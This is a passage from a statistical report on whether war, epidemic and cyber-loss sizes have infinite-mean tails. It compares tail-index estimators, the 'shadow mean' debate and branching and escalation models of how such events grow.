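The studies differ on whether breaches have become worse. Wheatley and colleagues found a falling tail index up to 2015, while Edwards and colleagues found no growth in breach sizes over almost the same years. Jung (2021), using a different database, found a jump in breach losses in 2014. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2021) found that breaches of more than 50,000 records occurred at a constant rate overall, but that those caused by hacking became larger and more frequent.

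Eling and colleagues found that the number of malicious incidents grew rapidly, but the size of their losses showed no clear change. They also estimated the tail index over moving two-year windows. For the number of records exposed, the index stayed below one for malicious incidents and fell after 2016 for negligent ones. The windows for financial losses contain few large events, so apparent shifts in those estimates could easily be noise.

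Data for recent years are also incomplete, because incidents in the Advisen data went unnoticed for an average of 182 days and took another 836 days to enter the database. If large incidents enter sooner than small ones, the tail for the latest years will look too heavy, whereas if long lawsuits delay the largest losses, it will look too light. All the loss records end by 2021, before attackers began to use AI agents widely.

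### Whether the French result contradicts the others

The tails of the French complaints and the Advisen losses hardly overlap. The largest French loss is about €8.1 million, while the quartiles of Advisen's malicious losses suggest that the top 87, which Hall's rule selects, begin at around $30 million. An index of 1.47 for French losses above €100,000 therefore cannot conflict with an index of 0.90 for Advisen losses above a threshold several hundred times higher.

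The two records differ sharply where they overlap. The number of French losses falls with an index of about 1.6 between €100,000 and €400,000, while Advisen's malicious losses fall with an index of only 0.35 between $150,000 and $1.11 million. The choice of threshold or estimator cannot explain a gap that large, because both indices come directly from counts of losses. The difference must come from the victims, who are mostly individuals in the French record and organisations in Advisen's, and from how each loss came to be recorded.

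Dacorogna and colleagues go too far when they conclude that cyber risk as a whole has a finite expected loss. Whether company losses have a finite mean remains an open question. If their mean is infinite, the overall mean is too, however many French fraud victims are added, because the heaviest tail in a mixture of populations eventually dominates.

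## What small samples and different estimators can settle

The studies of wars, epidemics and cyber losses use the same few estimators, so their sampling errors are easy to compare. Judged by sampling error alone, 51 wars are enough to establish an infinite mean, but 25 epidemics are not. Both conclusions depend on the fitted model being right and the record being complete, and most of the remaining doubt is about those two assumptions.

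### Sampling error

Above the threshold of an exact Pareto tail, the logarithm of an event's relative size follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. Hill's estimate of ξ is the average of k such logarithms, so its standard error is ξ/√k. For the tail index this becomes

SE(α̂) ≈ α/√k.

With 25 events the error is 20 percent of the estimate, and with 100 events it is 10 percent.

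The generalized Pareto distribution has a second parameter, the scale, and estimating it from the same events costs precision. Drees, Ferreira and de Haan (2004), in *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index*, prove that in large samples the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ is approximately normal, with

SE(ξ̂) ≈ (1 + ξ)/√k.

At ξ = 1 this is twice Hill's error, so the generalized Pareto fit needs four times as many events for the same precision.

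The table applies these formulas to four fits. Each interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, calculated for this report rather than taken from a published source.

| Fit | Method | k | ξ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset, wars between states | Hill | 51 | 1.48–2.60 | 0.38–0.68 |
| Cirillo and Taleb, wars, raw tolls | generalized Pareto | 331 | 1.23–1.77 | 0.57–0.81 |
| Marani and colleagues, epidemic intensity | generalized Pareto | 151 | 1.02–1.78 | 0.56–0.98 |
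| Cirillo and Taleb, epidemic deaths | generalized Pareto | 25 | 0.59–2.65 | 0.38–1.69 |

Clauset's war data are strongly inconsistent with an index of one if their tail is truly Pareto. With that index, the average logarithm of war size relative to the threshold would be close to 1 for 51 wars, with a standard error of 0.14. The actual average, which is the estimate of ξ, is 1.89, more than six standard errors higher. But much of this certainty comes from fixing the scale in advance. If a generalized Pareto fit to the same wars gave the same ξ, its standard error would be 0.40, and the estimate would be only 2.2 standard errors above one.

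The interval for epidemic intensity has its lower end just above ξ = 1, while the interval for epidemic deaths starts at 0.59. Cirillo and Taleb argue that the variance, at least, is infinite in any case. The intervals support this, because the variance is infinite whenever ξ is at least 0.5. The average death toll of past epidemics would then be an unreliable estimate of the true mean, even if that mean were finite.

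Distinguishing α from one takes far more data when α is close to one. If the true index is one, the standard error of Hill's estimator is 1/√k, so an estimate of 0.9 differs significantly from one only when k reaches about (1.96/0.1)², or 380. An estimate of 0.8 needs about 100 events. A generalized Pareto fit needs about 1,240 and 250 events, respectively. These counts are too low for a reliable test. If the true index is 0.9, about half of all samples give an estimate above 0.9, so 380 events give Hill's estimator only about a 50 percent chance of a significant result. An 80 percent chance takes about 740 events, or 170 if the true index is 0.8.

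At the rate in Clauset's record, 380 wars above his threshold would take over 1,300 years to occur. Cyber incidents accumulate much faster, but the index of 0.90 for malicious losses in the Advisen data is based on only 87 incidents.

### Errors that the formulas ignore

Both formulas treat the threshold as known. In practice the analyst picks it after looking at the data, and a different sample might have led to a different choice. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (Murphy, Tawn and Varty, 2023) shows by simulation that confidence intervals that leave out this uncertainty contain the true value considerably less often than they should.

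To choose a threshold, they resample the exceedances of each candidate many times, fit a generalized Pareto distribution to each resample, and measure the average gap between the fitted quantiles and the resampled ones. They pick the threshold with the smallest average gap. They then add a second layer of resampling, in which the threshold can change, so that the final interval reflects the uncertainty of that choice. The resulting intervals have close to the intended coverage.

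Estimates of ξ can depend heavily on the threshold. The 154 measurements in a record of floods on the River Nidd in England give a ξ of about 0.5 at low thresholds, which means a heavy tail, and about −0.5 at high ones, which means that floods have a maximum size. The Nidd is a notoriously awkward case, and none of its estimates comes near an infinite mean, but it has more than twice as many observations as the list of 72 epidemics.

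The formulas also assume that the tail has the fitted shape. Drees and colleagues show that when the tail has only approximately that shape, the estimate centres on the wrong value. Lowering the threshold to gain events shrinks the standard error but usually increases this bias. A narrow interval from a low threshold can therefore be less trustworthy than a wide one from a high threshold, as with the French cyber complaints.

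Dependence between events weakens the evidence only moderately for wars. If large wars came in pairs of equal size, Clauset's 51 wars would contain as much information as about 25 independent ones, and every standard error would be 40 percent larger. The average logarithm would still be more than four standard errors above the value that an index of one implies. The problem could be worse for cyber losses, because a single software flaw can harm many companies at once.

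Missing events are harder to deal with. Cirillo and Taleb write that their results on wars would replicate even if they had missed a third of the data. Their resampling supports this for wars missing at random, but the gaps in the historical record are not random. Corral identifies the jackknife as a likely source of confusion. This method recalculates an estimate with some observations left out, which can correct an estimator's bias but not a bias in the record.

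A rough calculation suggests that unrecorded wars are unlikely to have lowered Clauset's index from one to 0.53. Suppose, as with the reporting of cyber losses, that an event's chance of being recorded grows as its size to the power c. The recorded index is then α − c, where α is the true index. For the true index to be one, c would have to be 0.47, and a war at Clauset's threshold would have had less than 3 percent of the Second World War's chance of entering the catalogue. That is hard to believe of wars between states since 1823, even with colonial wars missing.

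For the epidemic deaths, the same calculation requires that an epidemic at the threshold had about 8 percent of the Black Death's chance of entering the list. That is also implausible for recent centuries, but not for the period before 1500, because the list has only six large epidemics from those nineteen centuries and 19 from the five centuries since.

### Why Hill's formula favours heavy tails

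Hill's estimate of ξ is an average of logarithms of numbers greater than one, so it is positive whatever the data look like. For example, if events are spread evenly between 100 and 200 and the threshold is 100, the tail is very thin because no event can exceed 200. Yet for a large sample, Hill's formula gives a ξ of 0.39.

Hill's estimator can even imply an infinite mean when the tail is thin. It does so when its estimate of ξ exceeds one, which happens whenever the geometric mean of the values above the threshold is more than e (about 2.7) times the threshold. If the excesses over the threshold follow an exponential distribution with an average of ten times the threshold, Hill's formula gives a ξ of about 2.0 and a tail index of 0.5. A generalized Pareto fit to the same events would correctly give a ξ near zero. Hill's error comes from setting the threshold too low for a distribution that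 is not a power law, and neither the estimate nor its standard error would reveal it.

Log-normal data produce a gentler version of the same problem. Hill's formula returns an average steepness of the survival function above the threshold, and a log-normal's curve keeps steepening, so α̂ rises with the threshold. Corral derived the value of ξ̂ to expect at each threshold u when the logarithms have mean μ and standard deviation σ:

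ξ̂(u) = μ − ln u + σ φ(z)/[1 − Φ(z)], with z = (ln u − μ)/σ.

Here φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function. With the parameters of his log-normal fit to the 72 epidemics, the formula gives a tail index of 0.35 above 33,100 deaths, 0.46 above 364,000 and 0.65 above 10 million. The estimates from the actual epidemics are 0.34, 0.45 and about 0.6.

More data would not correct the estimate if the threshold stayed at 33,100 deaths. With 10,000 log-normal epidemics above that threshold, Hill's formula would give a tail exponent of about 0.347 with a standard error of 0.003. That would look like overwhelming evidence of an infinite mean, even though the true mean is finite. The threshold would have to rise to about one billion deaths before the estimate reached 0.95.

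### Three estimates from 25 epidemics

The 25 largest epidemics in Cirillo and Taleb's list show how much the estimators can differ on a single sample. The generalized Pareto estimate is Cirillo and Taleb's, converted to a tail index. The other two were calculated from the same death tolls, with the threshold at 200,000 deaths.

| Estimator | α | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hill | 0.40 ± 0.08 | 0.24–0.55 |
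| Corrected rank-size regression | 0.51 ± 0.14 | 0.23–0.79 |
| Generalized Pareto | 0.62 ± 0.20 | 0.38–1.69 |

An analyst who used Hill's formula or the regression would report that the mean is infinite beyond reasonable doubt, but one who used the generalized Pareto distribution would report that it could be finite or infinite.

The reason lies in the scale parameter. Cirillo and Taleb's fit has a ξ of 1.62 and a scale of 1,174,700 deaths, and the first number divides into the second about 725,000 times. With those values, the probability that an epidemic above the threshold exceeds x deaths is

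[(x + 525,000)/725,000]^(−0.62).

This is Hill's Pareto model with 525,000 deaths added to every toll and to the threshold. Applying Hill's formula to the shifted tolls gives a ξ of 1.62. On logarithmic axes, the fitted curve's steepness is only 0.17 at 200,000 deaths and 0.40 at one million, and it approaches 0.62 among the largest epidemics. Hill's formula assumes that the curve is straight from the threshold on, so the flatter stretch at the start lowers its estimate of the steepness. The regression gives the few largest epidemics more influence, so its estimate falls between the other two.

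Estimators agree much better when the tail is exactly Pareto. *Fast Tail Index Estimation for Power Law Distributions in R* (2020) applied seven of them, including maximum likelihood, least squares and the method of moments, to one artificial Pareto sample. All seven estimates of the tail index fell between 1.196 and 1.242. Wide disagreement on real data therefore suggests that the sample is small or that the tail is not exactly Pareto above the threshold. Both are probably true of the data on 25 epidemics. The generalized Pareto interval deserves more trust here because it is wider, to allow for a tail that departs from the Pareto form near the threshold.

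### What simulations show about bias

Simulations let researchers compare an estimate with a known true value. *Smooth tail index estimation* calls the small-sample bias of tail estimators severe and notes that few studies have examined it, although its own simulations concern thin tails.

*Bias-corrected empirical likelihood-based inference for the tail index under heavy-tailed models* (2026) draws 1,000 samples of 500 observations from several Burr distributions, which have the survival function (1 + x^τ)^(−λ) and a tail index of τλ. It sets τ to 1/λ, so the true index is always one, the border between a finite and an infinite mean. The distributions differ in how quickly their tails approach a power law. When they approach it slowly, the Hill estimator is substantially biased, and this bias largely determines how often the confidence intervals contain the true value.

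For one such distribution, with λ = 3 and a true index of one, Hill's formula applied to the largest tenth of the observations gives an index of about 0.64. Raising τ to 0.4 makes the true index 1.2, so the mean is finite, but the largest tenth still gives only about 0.77. With 50 exceedances out of 500 observations, a typical 95 percent interval would run from 0.56 to 0.98, which excludes every index with a finite mean, including the true one. Even the largest hundredth gives an index of about 1.00, below the true 1.2.

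This matters most for the cyber estimates, several of which come from applying Hill's formula or rank-size regression to a large share of the record. It also gives a second explanation for indices that drift upward as the threshold rises. A power law with a finite mean can produce this drift, so the drift alone doesn't show that the distribution is log-normal.

Very small samples can make several estimators unreliable at once. *Tails and probabilities for extreme outliers* (2018) compares estimators on exact Pareto data, on Fréchet data with a tail index of 0.5, and on a distribution known as the Hill horror, which makes Hill plots almost unreadable. Hill's formula does best on the exact Pareto data. On the Fréchet data, 100 observations are too few for Hill's formula and three rival estimators, because they converge too slowly. An estimator designed for the Fréchet distribution appears unbiased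 at that sample size, but using it requires knowing that the data are Fréchet. No one knows whether epidemic deaths follow that distribution, and the list of epidemics has only 72 entries.

Some newer estimators try to remove the bias by modelling how the logarithms of the largest events depart from a pure power law. *Estimation of the tail index of Pareto-type distributions using regularisation* (2022) proposes several based on weighted regression and reports that their estimates change less with the number of exceedances than Hill's do, so they depend less on the choice of threshold. They could be worth trying on the cyber records, which have enough events. They still assume that the tail approaches a power law at large enough sizes, and log-normal data have no true index to estimate.

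### Cirillo and Taleb's shadow means

To recover a finite mean from an infinite-mean fit, Cirillo and Taleb use the logarithmic transformation introduced earlier, which stretches death tolls Y between a lower bound L and the world population H onto a scale Z with no upper bound. After fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the stretched tolls, they convert them back into deaths:

Y = H − (H − L) e^((L − Z)/H).

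Averaging Y over the fitted tail gives the shadow mean,

E[Y] = L + (H − L) e^s s^α Γ(1 − α, s), with s = ασ/H,

where σ is the scale and Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function. Reversing the transformation turns impossible tolls into possible ones. With H at 8 billion, a stretched toll of 8 billion becomes 5.1 billion deaths, 16 billion becomes 6.9 billion, and 40 billion becomes 7.9 billion.

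For wars that killed more than 145,000 people, rescaled to the population of 2015, Cirillo and Taleb report a shadow mean of 36.9 million deaths and a sample mean of 17.7 million. The shadow mean is 2.08 times the sample mean, and this ratio falls from 2.88 at a threshold of 50,000 deaths to 1.85 at one million. Raising H, the upper bound on deaths, from 7.2 to 9 billion increases the shadow mean only to 40.4 million, and Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the exact bound hardly matters.

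The published shadow means do not quite follow from the fitted parameters. For wars, the formula gives about 30.5 million deaths with the fitted values, or 1.7 times the sample mean. For epidemics above 200,000 deaths, the discrepancy is larger and in the opposite direction, since the fitted shape and scale give about 57 million instead of the published 20.1 million. The formula gives the published figure only with a scale of about 211,000 deaths, which Cirillo and Taleb derive for the distribution of all 72 epidemics. Because 34.7 percent of the epidemics exceed the threshold, and 34.7 percent of 57 million is about 20 million, the published figure seems to average the deaths from large epidemics over all 72. If so, 57 million is the right figure to compare with the sample mean of 13.9 million.

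Sampling error is then large enough to account for the difference. Lowering ξ by one standard error, with the scale held fixed, reduces the 57 million to about 14 million, almost exactly the sample mean. Raising ξ by one standard error increases it to almost 150 million.

### Corral's objection

Even if ξ were known exactly, the answer would depend on how the tail behaves near the size of the world population, H. In his 2024 paper, Corral objects that the transformation has no physical justification and that it concentrates probability near total extinction. The power law assigns some probability to stretched tolls above H, and reversing the transformation moves all of it below H. The density of deaths then grows roughly as 1/(H − Y) as the toll Y approaches H, and becomes infinite there.

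If the tail above 200,000 deaths is Pareto with an index of 0.62, and H is 8 billion, the stretched toll has a 0.14 percent chance of exceeding H. About one in 700 epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people would therefore kill more than 63 percent of humanity. By a rough calculation, those epidemics contribute about 10 million deaths to the transformation's mean of 26.5 million.

Corral kept the same Pareto tail and changed only the assumption about the largest tolls:

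| Assumption | Mean, millions of deaths |
|---|---|
| Exponential decline on a scale of 80 million deaths | 2.7 |
| Variant of the transformation, with tolls raised to the power 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Exponential decline on a scale of 800 million deaths | 6.6 |
| Exponential decline on a scale of 8 billion deaths | 16.3 |
| Pareto distribution cut off at 8 billion | 18.3 |
| Variant of the transformation, with tolls raised to the power 0.5 | 20.7 |
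| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 26.5 |
| Every toll above 8 billion counted as 8 billion | 29.9 |
| Average of the recorded epidemics | 14.0 |

The cut-off Pareto distribution is simple enough to check by hand. Its mean is

[αL/(1 − α)] × [(H/L)^(1−α) − 1] / [1 − (L/H)^α].

With L at 200,000 deaths, H/L is 40,000. If α is 1/1.62, or 0.6173, the first factor is about 322,600. Raising 40,000 to the power 0.3827 gives 57.7, so the second factor is 56.7. The denominator is 0.9986. The result is 18.3 million, as Corral reports. Rounding α to 0.62 gives 18.0 million.

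Corral finds it strange that this abrupt cut-off gives a lower mean than Taleb and Cirillo's transformation, which they call smooth. In *On the Shadow Moments of Apparently Infinite-Mean Phenomena* (2018), they name smoothness as the central difference between their approach and simple truncation. Part of the dispute is about what "truncation" means. *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2016) uses "hard truncation" to mean counting every loss above the limit as equal to the limit, which is the assumption that gives 29.9 million in Corral's table. Corral's cut-off instead spreads the probability above the limit over the rest of the distribution. Taleb and Cirillo's transformation is smoother than hard truncation, and puts far more weight on extinction than Corral's cut-off does.

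Moving the excess probability down to the limit makes sense in the example that motivated it, because a $15 billion loss ruins a bank worth $10 billion exactly as a $10 billion loss would. Epidemics have no obvious counterpart. There is no reason to treat an extrapolated toll of 16 billion as the near-extinction of humanity rather than as a sign that the curve extends too far.

Corral argues that world population is a poor upper bound because outbreaks do not reach everyone. He would prefer to derive the cut-off from how the size of an epidemic depends on the size of the region it can reach, but the historical lists do not record where the deaths occurred.

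His alternatives are not all equally credible, however. If the probability of larger tolls fell exponentially on a scale of 80 million deaths, the chance that 25 large epidemics would include one as deadly as the Black Death would be under 2 percent, by a calculation from his formula. That casts doubt on the lowest figure in the table, which depends on this assumption. Under the assumption behind the next lowest figure, 3.9 million, the chance is about 15 percent, so the plausible range still covers a factor of nearly eight.

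The assumptions are hard to tell apart because most of them differ only where there are no data. The cut-off, unlimited and transformed Pareto distributions nearly coincide up to about one billion deaths. Corral calculates that a record of 72 epidemics would have about a 1 percent chance of including one larger than that. This is too low, because he starts the power law at 1,000 deaths, although its index comes from epidemics above 200,000. Starting it at 200,000 and counting only the 25 epidemics above that level raises the chance to about 12 percent, or about 25 percent under Cirillo and Taleb's generalized Pareto fit. But 13 of those 25 began before 1800, when fewer than a billion people were alive.

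## Models of how wars, epidemics and cyber incidents grow

Historical records contain too few extreme events to determine the shape of the tail, so researchers also model how small events grow into large ones. These models can give reasons to expect a power law to continue beyond the largest recorded events, or to end.

### Escalation within wars

A war can become very large by starting with intense fighting, by lasting a long time or by escalating. In their 2025 study, Clauset and colleagues compared these routes using PRIO's annual battle deaths for 1946–2008. They treated each year's deaths as the previous year's multiplied by a random escalation factor λ:

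x_(t+1) = λ_t x_t.

The data yielded 1,415 factors from 188 civil wars and 97 from 18 interstate wars. About 44 percent of the civil-war factors equal exactly one, largely because the compilers often divided a period's total evenly among its years. Among the rest, a tenfold rise is about as common as a tenfold fall. In each further year of war, annual deaths have roughly a 10 percent chance of doubling and a 1 percent chance of rising tenfold or more.

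Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year tend to de-escalate, and the tendency strengthens with size. Interstate wars show no such tendency. Clauset and colleagues suggest that rebels are less able than states to tax and conscript, and that a civil war draws on one country's population while an interstate war can spread through alliances. This contrast matters for the tail, but it rests on only 97 interstate factors.

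They simulated each civil war by drawing its duration, its first-year deaths and a growth factor for each later year from the recorded values, taking each factor from wars of similar size at that point. The simulated totals closely match the real ones without any fitted parameters. A version without escalation, which multiplies first-year deaths by duration, produces too few wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths. The match mainly checks consistency, because the inputs come from the same wars as the totals. *The Evolution of Civil War Severity, 1816–2005* (Miranda, Perondi and Gleditsch, 2016) gives some outside support. It uses a record that starts 130 years earlier and finds that civil wars do not appear to follow a power law.

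Annual data on interstate wars are too sparse to be modeled the same way, so Clauset and colleagues adapted the civil-war model and compared six versions of it with the 95 interstate wars since 1823. In every version except the first, they multiplied the first-year deaths of civil wars by 20 and drew escalation factors that did not depend on a war's current size.

| Version | Escalation | Match with the 95 wars |
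|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | too few large wars |
| 2 | one factor a year | slightly too few of the largest |
| 3 | amplified, equivalent to two factors a year | close |
| 4 | one factor a year, with the longer durations of civil wars | wars too large |
| 5 | three factors a year | close |
| 6 | one factor a year, from a smooth power law | close |

This is a better test, because the factors come mostly from civil wars after 1946 and the totals come from interstate wars over two centuries. But the researchers chose the multiplier of 20 to reflect the greater size of interstate wars, and they tried several speeds of escalation on the same 95 totals. Three versions fit about equally well, so it is not possible to tell from the record how fast interstate wars escalate.

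Whether the model implies an infinite mean depends on the tail of the escalation factors. If the factors are independent and have mean m, a war of T years has expected deaths of

x_1 (1 + m + m² + … + m^(T−1)),

which is finite whenever m is. The fitted density exponent of the factors is 2.1 ± 0.1, a tail index of about 1.1, so m is finite by a margin of only one standard error. The third version makes the problem worse, because the study describes it in two ways. The main text has two separate factors for each year, which leaves the index at about 1.1. The appendix has a single factor squared, which halves the index to about 0.55, close to Clauset's 0.53 for real wars. The expected size of a war would be finite under the first description and infinite under the second.

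In practice, the first five versions use only recorded factors and durations of limited length, so every simulated war has a maximum size. That maximum does not depend on the warring countries' populations or on how long they could pay for the fighting. The model therefore explains how wars could reach the sizes on record, but not where growth would stop. In the version published in *Science Advances* in August 2026, Clauset and colleagues cautiously call escalation "a plausible mechanism" for Richardson's law.

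The model's forecasts are extremely wide. For hypothetical civil wars that begin in 2025 or 2060, the most likely toll is around 50,000 battle deaths in China or India and around 10,000 in the United States or Nigeria, but most of the probability is spread between 1,000 and one million. Part of this range comes from deaths in the first year, which the model does not explain. The share of the population killed in that year has varied from about one in 100 million to one in 100. Clauset and colleagues also simulated the future of wars that were under way in Turkey, Ethiopia and Myanmar in 2008, but did not compare the results with what happened.

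### Events within wars and whole wars

Single attacks and battles have density exponents near 2.5 (a tail index of 1.5), while whole wars have density exponents of about 1.5 to 1.7. Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict*, used a simulation to show how both can be true. They gave each of 1,000 wars its own event exponent, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and drew its number of events from a log-normal distribution. When they added up the deaths in each war and fitted power laws to samples of 100 wars, the exponents clustered between 1.5 and 1.7. They attribute this to a few wars that combine very many events with an unusually high share of large ones, which flattens the curve.

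Adding up events does not by itself lower the index. If every war had the same number of events, all drawn from a power law with an index of 1.5, the largest totals would come from wars with one enormous event, and the totals would also have an index of 1.5. The lower index must therefore come from differences between wars. With the chosen bell curve, about 16 percent of the simulated wars have an event exponent below 2, so their event sizes have an infinite mean by assumption.

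Spagat and colleagues report that the result holds for other choices of the spread. If the spread is small, most of the flattening of the curve must come from variation in the number of events, but a log-normal number of events can flatten it only over a limited range. Beyond that range, the index would return to that of the events. The simulation reconciles two sets of known exponents, but it is weak evidence that the mean size of a war is infinite.

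A theory from 2005 offers an explanation for the exponent of 2.5. It assumes that fighters gather in clusters that merge and occasionally scatter under threat, and that an attack kills in proportion to the size of the cluster that carries it out. If merging is more common than scattering, the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−2.5). According to *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, later tests used conflicts that began after the prediction was published, which is stronger evidence than most growth models have.

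The theory now also allows large clusters to be more or less robust. It can therefore produce any exponent from 1.5 to 3.5, which makes it much harder to refute. *Explaining conflict violence in terms of conflict actor dynamics* (Tkacova, Idler and colleagues, 2023) uses it to explain why exponents differ between regions and periods in Colombia. *Simple fusion-fission quantifies Israel-Palestine violence and suggests multi-adversary solution* (2024) applies it to exponents between 2.0 and 2.5, and to a shift to 2.0 after October 7, 2023. An exponent of 2.0 corresponds to a tail index of one, so even the sizes of events within a war do not always have a clearly finite mean.

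A different mechanism can produce similar patterns. *Emergent regularities and scaling in armed conflict data* (2019) groups about 100,000 reports of African conflict from 1997–2016 into "conflict avalanches" by joining events that are close in space and time. *A scaling theory of armed conflict avalanches* by Lee, Daniels and colleagues (2020) models conflict as branching at random across a fractal lattice of places and then growing at each of them. A good fit to the death tolls therefore cannot establish which mechanism produced them.

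### Epidemics as branching processes

In a branching process, each case infects a random number of other people, R on average, and each of them infects others in the same way. Starting from one case, the expected total number of cases is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) if R is below 1. At R = 1, every generation adds one expected case, so the sum is infinite.

Ben-Naim and Krapivsky (2012), in *Scaling Behavior of Threshold Epidemics*, give a short derivation of the full distribution. Suppose infected people recover at rate one and infect others at rate R. The first case either recovers before infecting anyone, with probability 1/(1 + R), or infects someone, with probability R/(1 + R). After an infection there are two independent outbreaks, each starting from one case. The probability G_n that the outbreak reaches exactly n cases is therefore 1/(1 + R) for n = 1, and for larger n

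G_n = [R/(1 + R)] Σ G_i G_j,

where the sum runs over all pairs with i + j = n. At R = 1 this gives 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16 for one, two and three cases.

To find the tail, combine the probabilities into the function G(z) = Σ G_n z^n. The recursion then becomes a quadratic equation, (1 + R)G(z) = R G(z)² + z. At R = 1 its solution is G(z) = 1 − √(1 − z), and expanding the square root gives, for large n,

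G_n ≈ n^(−3/2) / (2√π).

The density exponent is 3/2, so the tail index is 1/2. Intuitively, this index follows from how long outbreaks last. At R = 1, an outbreak survives for t recovery times with probability 1/(1 + t), and one that survives that long has about t active cases, so its total grows as t². Reaching n cases therefore requires surviving for about √n recovery times, which has a probability of about 1/√n.

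When R is below one, this power law holds only up to roughly [(1 + R)/(1 − R)]² cases. Beyond that, the probability of an outbreak falls exponentially with its size.

| R | Average outbreak | Power law ends near |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 cases | 360 cases |
| 0.99 | 100 cases | 40,000 cases |
| 0.999 | 1,000 cases | 4 million cases |
| 1 | infinite | no end in an infinite population |

When R is above one, an outbreak either dies out early, with probability 1/R, or spreads to a sizeable share of the population.

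In a finite population, the power law ends even at R = 1, because people who have recovered are immune. After M cases in a population of N, immunity has lowered R by about M/N, so the power law ends near (N/M)² cases. Setting this equal to M gives a largest outbreak of about N^(2/3) cases, which Ben-Naim and Krapivsky confirm by simulation. For eight billion people, that is a few million cases. According to *Size of Outbreaks Near the Epidemic Threshold*, the average outbreak grows as N^(1/3), which is about 2,000 cases for the same population.

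The limit would have been around half a million cases in the fourteenth century, when about 400 million people were alive. The Black Death killed far more people than that, so the largest epidemics must have spread with R above one for much of their course.

### Public reaction and superspreading

To get around this limit, Corral proposes that an epidemic with R above one grows until it alarms people, and their countermeasures then push R down to about one, which produces the index of 1/2. Without some such feedback, there is no reason for R to equal one. The same problem arises for earthquakes. Branching models of earthquakes also give the exponent 3/2, but *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (2012) acknowledges that a simple branching model does not explain how the Earth would reach the critical state.

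Manrubia and Zanette (2021), in *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R=1)*, show that the feedback can arise without government action. In their simulations of ten million people, individuals become more careful as infections rise and relax after taking a risk without falling ill. The epidemic comes in waves of decreasing size, and the average R approaches 1 as more waves pass. They offer this as an explanation for why the R of COVID-19 stayed near 1 in much of the world after the first waves.

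But holding R at one produces an index of 1/2 only when chance ends the outbreak, and chance matters only while cases are few. With m active cases at R = 1, all chains of infection die out within t recovery times with probability [t/(1 + t)]^m. For a million active cases, the median time for this to happen is about 1.4 million recovery times, or nearly 28,000 years if an infection lasts a week. Immunity, a vaccine or stricter measures would end the epidemic long before then, and its final size would depend on when they did.

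The index also changes if R is near one rather than exactly one. If R varies evenly between epidemics, up to a maximum of one, an outbreak of n cases needs an R within about 2/√n of one, which has a probability proportional to 1/√n. Even then, the chance of growing that large is only about 1/√n. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a tail that falls as 1/n, which is an index of 1. The fitted indices for epidemic deaths are too scattered to distinguish this case from an index of 1/2. Corral calls the argument highly idealized and denies that it strengthens the evidence from the historical list.

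Superspreading, in which a few people infect many others, mostly makes small outbreaks die out sooner. In *Stochasticity and heterogeneity in the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2* (2020), 63 percent of simulated outbreaks with superspreading had no secondary infections, compared with 7 percent in a model without it. The tail index of outbreak size at R = 1 remains 1/2 as long as the number of people each case infects has a finite variance.

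The tail index of outbreak size is higher when the number of people infected by one person has infinite variance. Falcó and Corral (2021), in *Finite-time scaling for epidemic processes with power-law superspreading events*, study outbreaks where this number follows a power law with a density exponent γ between 2 and 3. At R = 1, the chance of surviving to time t falls as t^(−1/(γ−2)), faster than with finite variance, but the surviving outbreaks have more active cases, in proportion to t^(1/(γ−2)). Their total size grows as t^((γ−1)/(γ−2)), so the chance of exceeding n cases falls as n^(−1/(γ−1)). With γ = 2.5, the tail index is 0.67. It stays below one throughout the range because every generation still adds one expected case, which makes the mean total size infinite. Falcó and Corral think the evidence for such extreme superspreading may be weak, and they warn that a power law in outbreak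 sizes is not evidence of it.

### One flaw, many firms

Cyber attacks can spread through software that many organisations share. In June 2017, attackers hid the malware NotPetya in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used to file taxes. Once inside a network, it copied itself between computers using stolen passwords and a flaw in Windows, and it reached multinationals through their Ukrainian operations. The shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and FedEx's subsidiary TNT each lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Estimates of the total damage reach about $10 billion.

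A database that lists each company's loss separately splits such an attack into many incidents, much as a list of battles splits up a war. If company losses have a finite mean, the tail index of the attack's total cost is the smaller of the tail indices of the company losses and the number of victims. Contagion could therefore make the mean total cost infinite even if each company's expected loss is finite.

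Existing models do not show that it does. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (Hillairet, Lopez and Sopgoui, 2026) adapts the standard epidemic model to companies, which move from susceptible to infected to recovered. Each company consists of subunits, and an infected subunit can infect others in the same company. The paper applies the model to attacks by the ransomware group LockBit between May and July 2024 and to a portfolio of 2,929 firms in the Paris region. The insurer's median loss over a 100-day episode was about two days of revenue.

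The tail of these losses comes mainly from firm size. The number of subunits per firm follows a power law with an index of 1.76, and a subunit can lose no more than its revenue, so the mean is finite by assumption. Hillairet and colleagues also cite evidence that firm sizes often follow Zipf's law, a power law with an index of about one. If losses were proportional to such sizes, their index would also be about one, close to the fitted values for malicious losses in company databases. Those values may therefore arise simply because some companies are enormous, without any contagion.

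LockBit is also a questionable test of contagion because criminals using its software choose and attack their victims, whereas NotPetya spread by itself. The researchers validated the contagion model on the same three-month episode they applied it to, so its performance in other attacks is unknown.

Other models make assumptions that limit how heavy the tail can be. In *A novel k-generation propagation model for cyber risk* (2024), an attack spreads through a tree-shaped network, and victims further from the first one lose less. If each victim infects R others and the loss per victim is multiplied by a constant β at each step, the expected total is finite whenever Rβ is below one. *A Bivariate Compound Dynamic Contagion Process for Cyber Insurance* (Jang and Oh, 2020) combines shocks that hit two lines of business at once with attacks that trigger further attacks. It calculates premiums from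 the moments of the total loss, which is possible only if those moments are finite.

*Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) uses a Hawkes process to model how often attacks occur. In this process, each attack temporarily raises the rate of new ones. The attacks set off by one initial attack again form a branching process, so their mean number is finite unless each attack triggers at least one more on average.

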